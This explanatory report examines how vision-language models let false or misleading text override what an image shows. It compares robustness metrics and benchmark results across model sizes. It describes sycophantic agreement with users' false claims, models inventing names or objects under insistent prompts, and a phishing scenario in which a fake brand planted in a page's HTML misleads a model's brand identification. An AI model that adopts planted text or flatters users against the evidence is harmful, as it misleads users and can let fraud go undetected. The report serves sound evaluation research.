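# Robustness of vision-language models to textual bias in prompts across model sizes

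## What is textual bias in a vision-language model, and how is robustness to it scored?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read scanned documents, operate websites from screenshots and answer questions about charts. In most of these uses, the image comes with text, such as a caption, a retrieved article, the code of a web page or a remark from the user. If the text is wrong and the image is clear, a reliable model should base its answer on the image, but VLMs often rely on the text instead.

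Textual bias is a vision-language model's tendency to let text lead it to an answer that the image does not support. The text can be in the prompt or in the training data, which leaves the model with expectations about how things usually look. A model is robust to textual bias if it answers correctly despite this influence. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Words or Vision* that a phishing site can plant a false brand name in its HTML code, so that a model asked which brand the screenshot shows reports the planted name and the fraud goes unnoticed.

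### How a VLM takes in an image

Most current VLMs have three parts, as *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) describes. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). A connector, usually a small network, converts each vector to the length the language model expects. The language model then takes the converted vectors and the text of the prompt as input and generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

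In Qwen3-VL, a model family from Alibaba's Qwen team, the connector is a two-layer network that compresses each 2×2 block of visual features into one visual token. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model also adds features from three levels of the encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model. The previous generation, Qwen2.5-VL, was simpler. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes its image vectors as entering the language model's context like the embedding of any other token.

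Nothing in this design gives the image priority. A caption with the word "orange" and a patch of purple pixels both reach the language model as vectors in one sequence, and how much each counts depends on what the model learned in training. The language model also learned what colour carrots are from text, long before it processed any images. The Qwen team built Qwen3-VL on existing Qwen3 language models, first trained only the connector on about 67 billion tokens, and then trained all three parts together.

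### What "size" counts

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, so a "7B" model has seven billion of them. Most of a VLM's parameters are in its language model. *Efficiently Serving Large Multimodal Models Using EPD Disaggregation* (2025) reports that MiniCPM-V 2.6, an "8B" VLM, has 0.4B parameters in its vision encoder and 7.6B in its language model. InternVL2-26B is more evenly split, with 6B and 20B.

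Comparing two sizes of a vision-language model often means comparing two language models with nearly the same vision encoder. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) lists the encoders for four open-weight families, whose parameters anyone can download. Google's Gemma 3 uses one frozen 0.4B encoder at 4B, 12B and 27B. Qwen3-VL has a 0.3B encoder in its 2B and 4B models and a 0.4B encoder in everything larger, up to 235B. InternVL3.5 is an exception, with a 0.3B encoder in models up to 14B and a 5.5B encoder in the 38B model. If its 38B model resists misleading text better than its 14B model, either the encoder or the language model could be the reason.

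A second complication is that some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. A dense model uses all of them for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into parallel subnetworks ("experts") and routes each token through a few. *Theia* (2026), a project that generated image captions at scale, used one of each kind from the Qwen3.5 family. The dense 4B model runs all 4 billion parameters on each token, while the 35B-A3B model activates 9 of its 256 experts, or about 3 billion parameters. The second model has almost nine times as many parameters as the first but uses fewer per token. The "A3B" in its name is the active count. The name ZAYA1-VL-8B doesn't include one, but *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) lists 9.2B total parameters and 1.4B active.

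Conclusions about scale can depend on whether models are compared by total parameters or by active parameters, the ones used for each token. Saxena and colleagues searched ordinary benchmarks, with no misleading text added, for question categories where a smaller model beat a larger one from the same family by a net five questions or more. Ordering models by total parameters, they found 375 such cases in 10,434 comparisons. They then kept only pairs in which the larger model had at least twice the active parameters, which left 239 cases in 8,214 comparisons, a rate of 2.9%, compared with 6.1% among the comparisons they dropped. Some of the apparent failures of scale therefore came from "larger" models that used fewer parameters per token than the smaller ones, or not many more.

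Saxena and colleagues left out proprietary models, which users can reach only through the owner's service, because these models have no published parameter counts. Labels such as "mini" or "Haiku" give a model's rank in its maker's range, so they can suggest that one model is smaller than another, but not how much smaller.

### One photograph, four prompts

Suppose a photograph shows a purple carrot on a wooden board. Purple carrots exist, but the human writing used to train a model will mention orange ones far more often. The table gives four ways to ask about the carrot's colour.

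| Prompt | Text that accompanies the photograph | Possible sources of the answer "orange" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | "What colour is the carrot?" | The model's own expectation, or poor eyesight |
| False premise | "What shade of orange is the carrot?" | The wording of the question, plus the above |
| False description | "An orange carrot lies on a wooden board. What colour is the carrot?" | The description, plus the above |
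| Confident user opinion | "I am certain this carrot is orange. What colour is it?" | The user's stated belief, plus the above |

The three misleading prompts support the same wrong answer, but each presents the model with a different problem. A question with a false premise has no correct answer as asked, so the model has to reject part of the question. A false description has no evident author and looks like the captions and retrieved passages that tend to be accurate in ordinary use. Deng and colleagues used a description of this kind for a photograph of a pizza with green pepper on it, which mentions "green broccoli florets". A user opinion adds a person to agree with, so the model may show sycophancy, which is agreeing with a claim because the user made it, against the evidence.

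Benchmarks categorize textual bias differently. *MM-SystemOneBias* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests conclusions attributed to a user, an earlier system or a software tool separately from false claims about what the image shows. It also tests strongly worded user opinions separately from plain ones. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) uses "multimodal contextual sycophancy" for any external text that overrides the image, including captions. It is safer to use "sycophancy" only for agreement with a user, because a model that adopts a false caption may be treating the caption as evidence.

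### Expectations from training, text in the prompt

An "orange" in reply to the neutral question would point to a language prior, the answer that a model's training makes likely before it processes the image. In *V-FAT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) call this internal corpus bias and distinguish it from external instruction bias, which comes from the prompt. Their benchmark tests the two biases separately and then together.

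The carrot prompts above do not distinguish following the prompt from relying on expectation, because "orange" is both the expected answer and the suggested one. One fix is to change the false text to "white". A model that answers "white" has then followed the prompt, while one that answers "orange" has relied on expectation.

Language priors can cause many errors even without added text. In April and May 2026, Lai and Huang asked six models about 499 images that defy common sense, with no text added. Accuracy ranged from 8.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 56.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.1 scored 26.3% on these images and 64.0% on ordinary photographs, but the two sets contain different pictures and questions, so language priors may not explain the whole gap. Models also do not always follow their priors. In an experiment on objects with the wrong colour, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal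 Model?* (2026) found that models reported the colour actually shown on 64 to 79% of clean images.

*The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026) separates the two influences with "flip pairs". One such pair is the purple carrot described as orange and an orange carrot described as purple. A model that follows the text will answer "orange" and then "purple", while one that follows the images will answer "purple" and then "orange". A model that answers "orange" both times has followed neither source consistently and favours one concept. Across four open-weight models of 0.5B to 8B, this third pattern made up between 27.9% and 40.6% of pairs. For LLaVA-1.6, it was about as common as following the text in both halves (40.6% against 40.9%). Most tests of textual bias have only the first photograph, so they would count that "orange" as following the text.

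### Four scores for robustness

Every score uses a model's answers to questions about images, some with misleading text and some without. Let $A_0$ be the model's accuracy without the text and $A_1$ its accuracy with it.

**Normalized accuracy** is the simplest:

$$\text{Norm} = \frac{A_1}{A_0}$$

A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% has a normalized accuracy of 75%. The value exceeds 100% if accuracy rises. On VQAv2, a set of questions about everyday photographs, Deng and colleagues measured Claude Sonnet's accuracy at 66.9% without added text and 68.2% with false descriptions, for a normalized accuracy of 101.9%.

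**The text preference ratio (TPR)**, also from Deng and colleagues, requires three runs per question: one with the image alone, one with the text alone, and one with both. The analysis keeps only the questions on which the first two runs gave different answers. Let $p_{\text{img}}$ be the share of these on which the combined run repeated the image-only answer, and $p_{\text{txt}}$ the share on which it repeated the text-only answer. Then

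$$\text{TPR} = \frac{p_{\text{txt}}}{p_{\text{txt}} + p_{\text{img}}}$$

A TPR of 80% means that the model sided with the text in 80% of the cases where it sided with either source. The model counts as siding with the image when it repeats the answer it gave from the image alone, whether or not that answer was right. TPR also doesn't measure how much weight a model gives to text. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) concludes that apparent "blind faith in text" can arise even when the model gives more weight to visual evidence.

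**The visual robustness score (VRS)** comes from Wang and colleagues, who sort answers into three bins: correct, matching the wrong answer that the text or the language prior suggests (the "trap"), and wrong in some other way. Let $A$ be the share of correct answers and $T$ the share of trap answers. The model's resistance is $R = 1 - T$, and VRS is the harmonic mean of accuracy and resistance:

$$\text{VRS} = \frac{2AR}{A + R}$$

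Two models that each answer 60% of questions correctly can have different VRS. If the first chooses the trap on the other 40%, its resistance is $R = 0.6$ and its VRS is 0.60. If the second chooses the trap on only 10% of questions and makes unrelated mistakes on the remaining 30%, its resistance is 0.9 and its VRS is $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.72$.

When a question allows only two answers, the right one and the trap, every error is a trap answer, so $T = 1 - A$, $R = A$, and VRS equals accuracy. More generally, $R - A$ is the share of unrelated mistakes, so VRS is never lower than accuracy and exceeds it only because of those mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that 59.0% of answers to multiple-choice questions followed the image and 31.9% followed the bias. On open-ended questions, the figures were 49.5% and 17.1%, with another 33.3% classed as "other". Applying the formula to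 these pooled shares gives a VRS of 0.63 for multiple-choice questions and 0.62 for open-ended ones, a difference of about one point, even though accuracy was 9.5 points lower on the open-ended questions.

**The error introduction rate (EIR)** follows individual questions. Li and colleagues define it as the share of originally correct answers that become wrong once misleading text is present:

$$\text{EIR} = \frac{\text{answers correct without the text and wrong with it}}{\text{answers correct without the text}}$$

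The sycophancy rate in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (2025), a study of user opinions, likewise starts from the questions a model answered correctly before the user gave an opinion. Tracking individual questions matters because gains and losses can cancel in an average. When Li and colleagues reordered the answer options, Qwen3.8-27B changed 24.19% of its answers but lost only 0.21% in net accuracy. However, a count of changed answers alone does not distinguish corrections from capitulations, as Huang and Zhang (2026) note in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, a study of text-only models.

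EIR still depends on what "without the text" means. Basavaraj and Chandel use a similar measure, but they start from the image plus an *accurate* document and count a lost answer only when the model switches to the text's false claim. The losses were 34.8% for InternVL3-8B and 71.4% for a 0.5B LLaVA model. Some of the lost answers had presumably come from the accurate document, so these figures are not comparable with an EIR that starts from the image alone.

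### Why the scores disagree

If a model correctly answers "purple" to the neutral question but answers "black" when given the false description, normalized accuracy falls and EIR rises because a right answer has become a wrong one. TPR does not reflect the change because "black" matches neither the image nor the description. Resistance does not fall because the model did not give the description's false answer.

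This effect is large in measured results. The figures below, from Deng and colleagues, are for VQAv2 with false descriptions. Newer models have since replaced both models shown.

| Model | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with false descriptions | Normalized accuracy | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 90.3% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 59.4% | 29.2% |

The two models have nearly the same TPR, but by normalized accuracy, one lost a tenth of its performance and the other two-fifths. This can happen because TPR leaves out answers that match neither the image nor the text. In an invented example with 100 conflicts, one model gives the image's answer 70 times, the text's answer 26 times and something else 4 times, so its TPR is 26/96, or 27%. Another gives the image's answer 50 times, the text's 21 times and something else 29 times. Its TPR is 21/71, or 30%,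 although it is far less reliable. Deng and colleagues also compare answers by exact match, so a reply that adopts the text's claim in slightly different words may be counted as "something else" too. A low TPR on its own is therefore weak evidence that a model resists text.

Starting accuracy causes a different kind of trouble. Misleading text can also turn a wrong answer right, by luck, especially on multiple-choice questions. If $c$ is the share of originally wrong answers that become right, then

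$$\text{Norm} = (1 - \text{EIR}) + c \cdot \frac{1 - A_0}{A_0}$$

The last term is tiny for a strong model but can be large for a weak one. If $c$ is 20% for both, a strong model that starts at 90% accuracy with an EIR of 40% ends at 56%, a normalized accuracy of 62%. A weak model that starts at 40% with an EIR of 50% ends at 32%, a normalized accuracy of 80%. The weak model lost a greater share of its correct answers but has a much higher normalized accuracy, because lucky guesses replaced many of the correct answers it lost.

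A similar effect may explain the results on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems that includes multiple-choice items. In tests by Deng and colleagues, false text lowered LLaVA-NeXT-34B's accuracy from 34.0% to 21.7%, a normalized accuracy of 63.8%, and GPT-4o mini's from 52.3% to 23.9%, a normalized accuracy of 45.7%. LLaVA-NeXT-34B appears more robust, though GPT-4o mini still answered more questions correctly with the false text present. The order reverses on DocVQA, where the answer is usually a specific string in a scanned document and guessing rarely helps. Normalized accuracy there was 23.6% for LLaVA-NeXT-34B and 55.0% for GPT-4o mini.

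VRS has the opposite problem. It has no baseline, so it also rewards general accuracy. Suppose a small model starts at 50% accuracy and a large one at 90%, and misleading text changes 30% of each model's correct answers to the trap answer. Suppose also that the answers that were already wrong stay wrong without matching the trap. EIR is 30% and normalized accuracy is 70% for both models, but VRS is 0.50 for the small model and 0.68 for the large one. Larger models in a family usually start from higher accuracy, so VRS can rise with size even when the text overturns the same share of correct answers. Normalized accuracy, in turn, can make a small model that guesses a lot appear more robust than a larger model in the same family. A comparison across sizes therefore needs to report starting accuracy alongside whichever score it uses, and preferably EIR as well.

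## How does accuracy change as the level of textual bias rises?

In January 2026, Wang and colleagues released V-FAT, a benchmark with three levels of increasing conflict between text and image. Accuracy changes unevenly across the levels. Averaged over the twelve models in the study, it falls from 74% to 73% to 70% on multiple-choice questions. When the models answer in their own words, it falls from 67% to 57%, then rises to 58%. Much of this unevenness comes from the benchmark's design, because the levels differ in more than the amount of bias.

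### How V-FAT builds its questions

V-FAT takes its images from two earlier collections of AI-generated pictures. For *VLind-Bench* (2024), Lee, Kim and colleagues used GPT-4 to write scenes that contradict common knowledge, such as the Statue of Liberty holding a sword, and DALL-E 3 to draw them. Graduate students removed faulty scenes and unclear pictures by vote, which left 302 scenes, each with a factual counterpart. The other is WEIRD, which Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) describe in *Through the Looking Glass*. They generated 2,000 samples of normal and strange situations and kept 824 after filtering by hand. People sorted the images into normal and strange with 82% accuracy, so some of the strange ones are not obvious.

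Wang and colleagues started from about 800 atypical images. They used multimodal models to turn each image-question pair into six test items, one per level in each of two formats, and had a separate model check the results. They report a total of 4,026 items. In the multiple-choice format, the options include what the image shows and the suggested wrong answer (the trap). In the open-ended format, the model replies with a short phrase, and a language model, deepseek-chat, judges whether it is correct. Wang and colleagues do not report comparing these judgments with human ones.

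The levels combine two kinds of image with two kinds of question. The purple carrot serves as an illustration here:

| | Neutral question | Prompt with a false premise |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary image** | (no such items) | Level 2: an orange carrot, and a prompt that calls it purple |
| **Atypical image** | Level 1: a purple carrot, and "What colour is the carrot?" | Level 3: a purple carrot, and a prompt that calls it orange |

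At level 1, only the model's expectation conflicts with the image. At level 2, only the prompt does. At level 3, both favour the same wrong answer.

The twelve models date from 2025. They include Qwen2.5-VL at three sizes and Qwen3-VL-8B with and without a thinking mode. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the four proprietary models and five of the open-weight ones.

| Model | Multiple choice: level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Open-ended: level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
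|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.5 | 83.1 | 77.2 | 68.5 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 92.1 | 78.8 | 95.4 | 80.5 | 71.2 | 77.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.2 | 59.6 | 55.0 | 62.3 | 64.6 | 49.0 |
| Seed 1.6 | 62.3 | 69.9 | 50.7 | 57.6 | 62.9 | 44.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 54.0 | 46.4 | 40.4 | 56.6 | 60.9 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.1 | 77.2 | 74.2 | 70.5 | 48.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 | 73.5 | 56.0 | 63.3 |
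| InternVL3-78B | 66.9 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 63.9 | 65.2 | 53.6 |
| GLM-4.6V (106B) | 77.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 | 69.2 | 50.0 | 59.6 |
| *Mean of all twelve* | *74.4* | *73.3* | *70.2* | *67.4* | *57.4* | *58.3* |

### How many questions each percentage rests on

Dividing 4,026 items by three levels and two formats gives 671 items per cell, but the published percentages do not match that number. GPT-5.1's 77.48% at level 1 falls between 519 correct answers (77.35%) and 520 (77.50%), and GLM-4.6V's 50.00% would require 335.5 correct answers. Both percentages are possible with 302 items, with 234 and 151 correct answers respectively. Of the 72 accuracies that Wang and colleagues print, 71 are possible with 302 items, although only about 3% of random two-decimal percentages would be. The exception, 67.72% for Qwen3-VL-8B in thinking mode, looks like a misprint for 67.22%, the value that the model's printed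 average implies.

VLind-Bench has exactly 302 scenes, so the published accuracies probably cover only the part of V-FAT that comes from it. This is an inference from the arithmetic, as Wang and colleagues do not mention a subset. Their other counts are also inconsistent. They give the total as 4,020, but mention 790 groups of images (enough for 4,740 items at six each) and list category sizes that add up to 1,971. If the accuracies do cover only the VLind-Bench items, the table excludes V-FAT's "social" category, which draws only on WEIRD.

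The smaller number of items makes the results less precise. With 302 items, an accuracy between 50% and 85% has a standard error of 2 to 3 points. The difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of up to 4 points, or somewhat less when both come from the same images. A gap of 3 or 4 points between two cells of the table could easily be due to chance.

### The middle level is not a middle dose

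Accuracy at level 2 often doesn't lie between accuracy at levels 1 and 3, as it would if the levels were increasing amounts of the same bias. Five of the twelve models score higher at level 2 than at level 1 in multiple choice, and five do so in open-ended answers. GPT-5.1 gains 6 points in multiple choice and 10 in open-ended answers. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-5.1 relies strongly on explicit instructions, so the way a task is phrased can help it even when the prompt is misleading.

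A simpler explanation is that level 2 uses ordinary images, which match the model's prior. When a prompt calls an orange carrot purple, both the photograph and the model's learned association between carrots and orange contradict the prompt. At level 1, that prior conflicts with the photograph. A model with a strong prior and some resistance to prompts should therefore do better at level 2, even if the false premise does not help it.

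V-FAT doesn't test ordinary images with a neutral question, so it can't measure how much the false premise lowers accuracy at level 2. For the same reason, there is no way to tell whether the two biases amplify each other, which level 3 was meant to measure. For example, the false premise lowers Claude Haiku 4.5's multiple-choice accuracy on atypical images by 11 points, from 66% to 55%. On ordinary images, its accuracy is 60% with the false premise and unknown without it. If the unknown figure were 90%, the premise would lower accuracy by 30 points on ordinary images, far more than on atypical ones, and the biases would overlap. If it were 65%, the drop would be only 5 points, and the biases would amplify each other.

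### Adding a false premise to an atypical image

Levels 1 and 3 make a better comparison because both use atypical images, and the main difference is that the level 3 prompt reinforces the expected answer.

In open-ended answers, all twelve models are less accurate at level 3. Accuracy drops by 9 points on average, ranging from 3 points for GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash to 13 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Seed 1.6. Some of these drops are within sampling error, but a drop in all twelve models is hard to attribute to chance, even given that they all answered the same questions.

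The multiple-choice results are much less uniform, with an average fall of only 4 points. Accuracy falls by 14 points for Gemma-3-12B, 12 for Seed 1.6 and 11 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and only these three falls are clearly larger than the sampling error. No other model falls by more than 6 points, and accuracy rises by 2 points for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 3 for Gemini-3-Flash. The change for GPT-5.1 would amount to one question out of 302.

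Wang and colleagues suggest that Gemini-3-Flash may have mechanisms for detecting strong conflict and returning to the visual evidence. Its gain would be 10 questions out of 302, which is weak evidence for such mechanisms. The results do support the claim that Gemini-3-Flash loses little or no accuracy when the prompt matches its expectations. Its visual robustness score (VRS) at level 3 is 0.895, compared with 0.567 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.514 for Seed 1.6.

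The same kind of false premise does more damage in open-ended answers, possibly because the options in a multiple-choice question put the correct answer in the prompt. If the correct answer is "purple", the multiple-choice prompt mentions both purple and the wrong colour, while the open-ended prompt mentions only the wrong one.

### Seeing the scene or going along with the question

Open-ended items at level 2 need separate treatment because, as Wang and colleagues describe them, the model is asked to explain the scene under the false premise. For example, an item might show an orange carrot and ask why it is purple. The model is marked correct only if it rejects the premise that the carrot is purple. A model that recognises the carrot as orange but treats the request as a hypothetical, or as an invitation to be helpful, is marked the same as one that misperceives the colour.

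Compliance appears to have a large effect on these scores. For five Qwen entries and GLM-4.6V, all open-weight, accuracy at level 2 is 29 to 34 points lower in open-ended answers than in multiple choice. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, picks the right option for 85% of the ordinary images but gives a correct open-ended answer for only 56%. At level 1, the gap for these six models is only 7 to 11 points. For the other six models, open-ended accuracy at level 2 is at most 8 points lower than multiple-choice accuracy, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-3-12B score higher on open-ended answers.

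Such a clean division is more likely to come from differences in training, which leaves some developers' models more likely to question a premise, than from poor visual recognition. These are the easier images, and the six models whose accuracy collapses choose the correct description for most of them when it is one of the options. The failure matters in practice because a user who asks a question with a false premise gets a wrong answer whatever the cause, but it is poor evidence of what a model can recognize in an image. The failure also explains why average open-ended accuracy is lowest at level 2, where seven of the twelve models (these six and Gemini-3-Flash) score lower than at level 3.

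### Which errors the text causes

Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into correct, trap and other. In multiple choice, trap answers made up 31.9% of all answers and nearly four-fifths of the errors. Among open-ended answers, they made up 17.1% of the total and only about a third of the errors, because unrelated mistakes were far more common.

Wang and colleagues conclude that listing options amplifies bias. It might, but it also affects how uncertain answers are counted. A model that can't identify what is in the picture must pick from a few options, one of which is the trap. With an open-ended question, the same model might write something vague or unrelated, which counts as "other". The multiple-choice figure therefore probably overstates how often text changes a model's answer. The open-ended figure may understate it, since the false premise can also lead a model to a wrong answer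 that doesn't match the trap.

Wang and colleagues report that other errors, or general failures, often exceed 40% in open-weight models and that V-FAT cannot trace them to the vision encoder, the connector or the language model. The split puts correct answers at 59.0% in multiple choice and 49.5% in open-ended answers, whereas the twelve models in the accuracy table average 72.6% and 61.0%. The split may cover the full set of items or a different selection of models. Either way, it gives a rough picture of the kinds of error and shouldn't be combined with the accuracies by level.

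### Changing only the strength of the text

In April and May 2026, Lai and Huang kept the image and the question fixed and varied the strength of one sentence of false text. The strong version is a confident description of a plausible scene that the image does not show. The medium version keeps the false claim but drops identifying details, as in "A woman is holding a bunch of balloons". The weak version is a hedged statement that the scene resembles a woman holding balloons. The table shows percentage accuracy on their 499 atypical images.

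| Model | No text | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3 | 39.1 | 48.3 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3 | 64.5 | 65.1 | 66.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 49.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | 39.3 | 44.6 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 56.2 | 73.9 | 71.3 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 35.7 | 34.7 | 41.3 | 41.7 |

GPT-5.1 is the only model whose accuracy collapses, and the drop comes suddenly at the strongest level of false text, after gains at the two milder levels. The other five models are more accurate with the strongest false text than with no text. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, rises from 9% to 52%.

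Two features of the experiment probably explain most of the gain in accuracy when false text was added. The first is the wording of the questions. One asks what food is usually heated in a microwave, and the correct answer is "ice cream" because the picture shows ice cream in a microwave. "Leftovers" would be a sensible answer to the literal question. A sentence about the scene, even a false one, may make it clearer that the question is about the picture. The second is that the prompts with added text also told the model to prioritise the image if the text and image conflicted, while the prompt without added text did not.

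That instruction was present at all three strengths, so comparing weak with strong text is fairer than comparing either with no text. The same five models still score higher with the strong text than with the weak, by 2 to 13 points. An outright contradiction may be easier to notice than a hedged one, which would make models more likely to apply the instruction. Lai and Huang caution that their versions differ in specificity, hedging and how firmly they refer to the image, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences matters.

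GPT-5.1's accuracy collapses under the strong text, with a 95% interval of 5.6% to 10.3%. It adopted the false claim in 92% of its answers, compared with 14% for Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct. People who labelled 200 of these GPT-5.1 answers agreed with the AI judge on 99.5% of them. However, the result depends heavily on which model wrote the text. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the original sentences, and when Lai and Huang had GPT-4o write new ones for 100 of the images, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0%. That 60-point difference is larger than the effect of any change of level in V-FAT.

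For GPT-5.1, the experiment also pairs ordinary photographs with biased text, a combination that V-FAT lacks. Accuracy on these photographs was 64.0% without text, 64.1% with weak text, 62.5% with medium text and 39.1% with strong text. Strong false text lowered accuracy by 25 points on ordinary images and 18 points on atypical ones, or by 39% and 70% of the starting accuracy. The two biases therefore appear to amplify each other when the drop is measured as a proportion, but not when it is measured in points. Neither conclusion is secure, because the two sets of images are not matched.

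### How hard the starting point is

Even without misleading text, the same model's accuracy on atypical images can vary widely between question sets. GPT-5.1 answered 68.5% of V-FAT's open-ended questions correctly at level 1, but only 26.3% of Lai and Huang's questions without added text. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues asked leading models to count things in altered versions of familiar images, such as an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe, and found an average accuracy of 17.05%. Removing the backgrounds raised accuracy by 21 points, which suggests that the familiar surroundings had been leading models to the familiar answer.

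Difficulty thus varies widely even when the prompt contains nothing false, and level 1 in V-FAT is one point in that range. A stripe count that contradicts a famous logo, for example, is much harder than a statue with a sword. The difficulty of level 1 also limits how far accuracy can fall by level 3, because a model that already gives the expected but wrong answer to most questions has few correct answers left for a misleading prompt to change.

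### More insistent prompts

A prompt can also be more insistent without containing more false information. In *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) made 800 images in which the name, time or object the prompt asks about is missing or unreadable. They asked nine open-weight models about each image at five levels of insistence. For a name badge, the prompts range from asking whether the name is clearly visible to ordering the model to give the name at once, "without refusal, explanation, or deviation".

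Between the mildest and the strongest prompt, the share of invented answers rose from 23% to 42% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 21% to 38% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 39% to 64% for DeepSeek-VL-7B. It stayed between 14% and 15% for InternVL2.5-8B. For Gemma-4-E4B, it rose from 1.5% at the first level to 13.5% at the third, then fell to 0.1% at the fifth. Some averages in the study's text differ from those in its table, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their exact size.

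As in V-FAT, the steps change more than one thing. The first prompt about a badge or clock is a yes-or-no question, and the later ones ask for a transcription, so part of the first rise could come from the change of task. In the items about missing objects, the fourth prompt changes the rule for answering as well as the tone, because it tells the model to answer "present" when uncertain. A low rate under the strongest pressure also doesn't necessarily mean that the model is using the image better. In one reply that Jiang and colleagues print for the strongest badge prompt, the model declines to disclose the name, citing privacy and security. It invents no name, but it implies that the badge has a readable one.

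## Which kinds of misleading text cost the most accuracy?

Text that gives a specific wrong answer to the question usually lowers accuracy far more than irrelevant text does. The size of the drop also depends on the source the text names, whether the text includes an argument for its claim, and the model. Even accurate text can lower accuracy if it leaves out the detail the question asks about.

### False, accurate and irrelevant text on the same questions

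Deng and colleagues took 5,500 questions from four domains: 1,000 each about everyday photographs (VQAv2), scanned documents (DocVQA) and visual mathematics (MathVista), and 2,500 about which brand a web page belongs to. They asked each question with three kinds of text, for 16,500 test items in total.

For each question about photographs, documents or mathematics, GPT-4o wrote a short "matching" description, which supports the correct answer even without the image, and a short "corrupted" description, which supports a wrong answer. The "irrelevant" text is a random Wikipedia passage. Each text followed a warning that it might contain errors, so the results show how warned models behave.

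Deng and colleagues checked the texts by removing the image. GPT-4o then answered 90% of the VQAv2 questions correctly from the matching text, 18% from the corrupted text and 19% from the irrelevant text. The table shows how each kind of text affected the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B, in per cent, when the image was present.

| Dataset | No added text | Matching | Irrelevant | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
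| VQAv2 | 85.5 | 92.8 | 83.7 | 50.8 |
| DocVQA | 90.5 | 95.1 | 89.9 | 57.5 |
| MathVista | 55.4 | 77.8 | 54.9 | 28.9 |

Corrupted text lowered the model's accuracy by 27 to 35 points, leaving 59%, 64% and 52% of its original accuracy on the three datasets. Irrelevant text lowered it by less than 2 points. In the published examples, the irrelevant text is a long paragraph and the corrupted descriptions are one sentence, so length does not explain the difference.

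The matching text added 22 points on MathVista. A model that ignored all added text would lose that gain, so Deng and colleagues tested helpful and harmful text together. Irrelevant text hurt some other models more. For example, it lowered Claude Haiku's accuracy on DocVQA from 69.5% to 57.8% and GPT-4o mini's accuracy on MathVista from 52.3% to 44.4%.

Phi-3.5, a small open-weight model from Microsoft, followed the text over the image more often when the text came before the image than when it came after.

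### A false brand name in a web page

The web-page questions imitate a step in phishing detection. A detector identifies the brand a page displays, then checks whether the page's address belongs to that brand. Deng and colleagues gave models a screenshot and text from the page's HTML, to which they had added an invented brand, as in "The official webpage of MobrisPremier". In the irrelevant condition, they replaced the page's text with a Wikipedia passage. The table shows percentage accuracy.

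| Model | Screenshot alone | With page text and a false brand | With a Wikipedia passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-D | 87.4 | 41.4 | 60.9 |
| Phi-3.5 | 84.4 | 60.7 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 89.7 | 86.5 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4o | 88.7 | 89.8 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 90.2 | 90.2 | 90.2 |

Molmo-7B-D lost more than half its accuracy to the false brand. Phi-3.5 and Qwen2-VL-7B lost far more to the Wikipedia passage, the opposite of the pattern on the other datasets.

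The way Deng and colleagues built the texts probably explains this reversal. They added the false brand to the page's own text, which in their published example still names the real brand, Adobe. The corrupted prompt therefore contained both the right and the wrong answer, while the Wikipedia passage contained neither. The prompt also told the model to name a brand even if it was unsure, which probably made it more likely to take a name from the unrelated passage. Phi-3.5's text preference ratio with the Wikipedia passages was 79%, so it often repeated the answer it had given from the passage alone.

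The brand test therefore understates how much a false brand could lower accuracy on a page that never names the real one. Some of its numbers are also unreliable. Deng and colleagues report LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with the false brand as 55.3% in one place and 62.5% in another.

### Irrelevant text that resembles the question

Systems that search for documents before answering often retrieve passages that share words with the question but are unrelated to the image. To imitate this, Deng and colleagues used the question as a search query and ranked passages with BM25, a standard formula that scores word overlap. Models followed the text more often as the passages became more similar to the question. With the closest match, Molmo-7B-D's text preference ratio exceeded 10%. It was already 9.4% with random passages in the main test, so the increase may be small.

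Li and colleagues varied the amount of irrelevant text instead. Their benchmark, MM-SystemOneBias (November 2026), has 5,323 questions with fixed sets of answers, drawn from nine public datasets. They include which button to click next on a web page, whether a robot has finished its task and whether a manufactured part has a defect. Li and colleagues changed one feature of the prompt at a time and compared each answer with the original.

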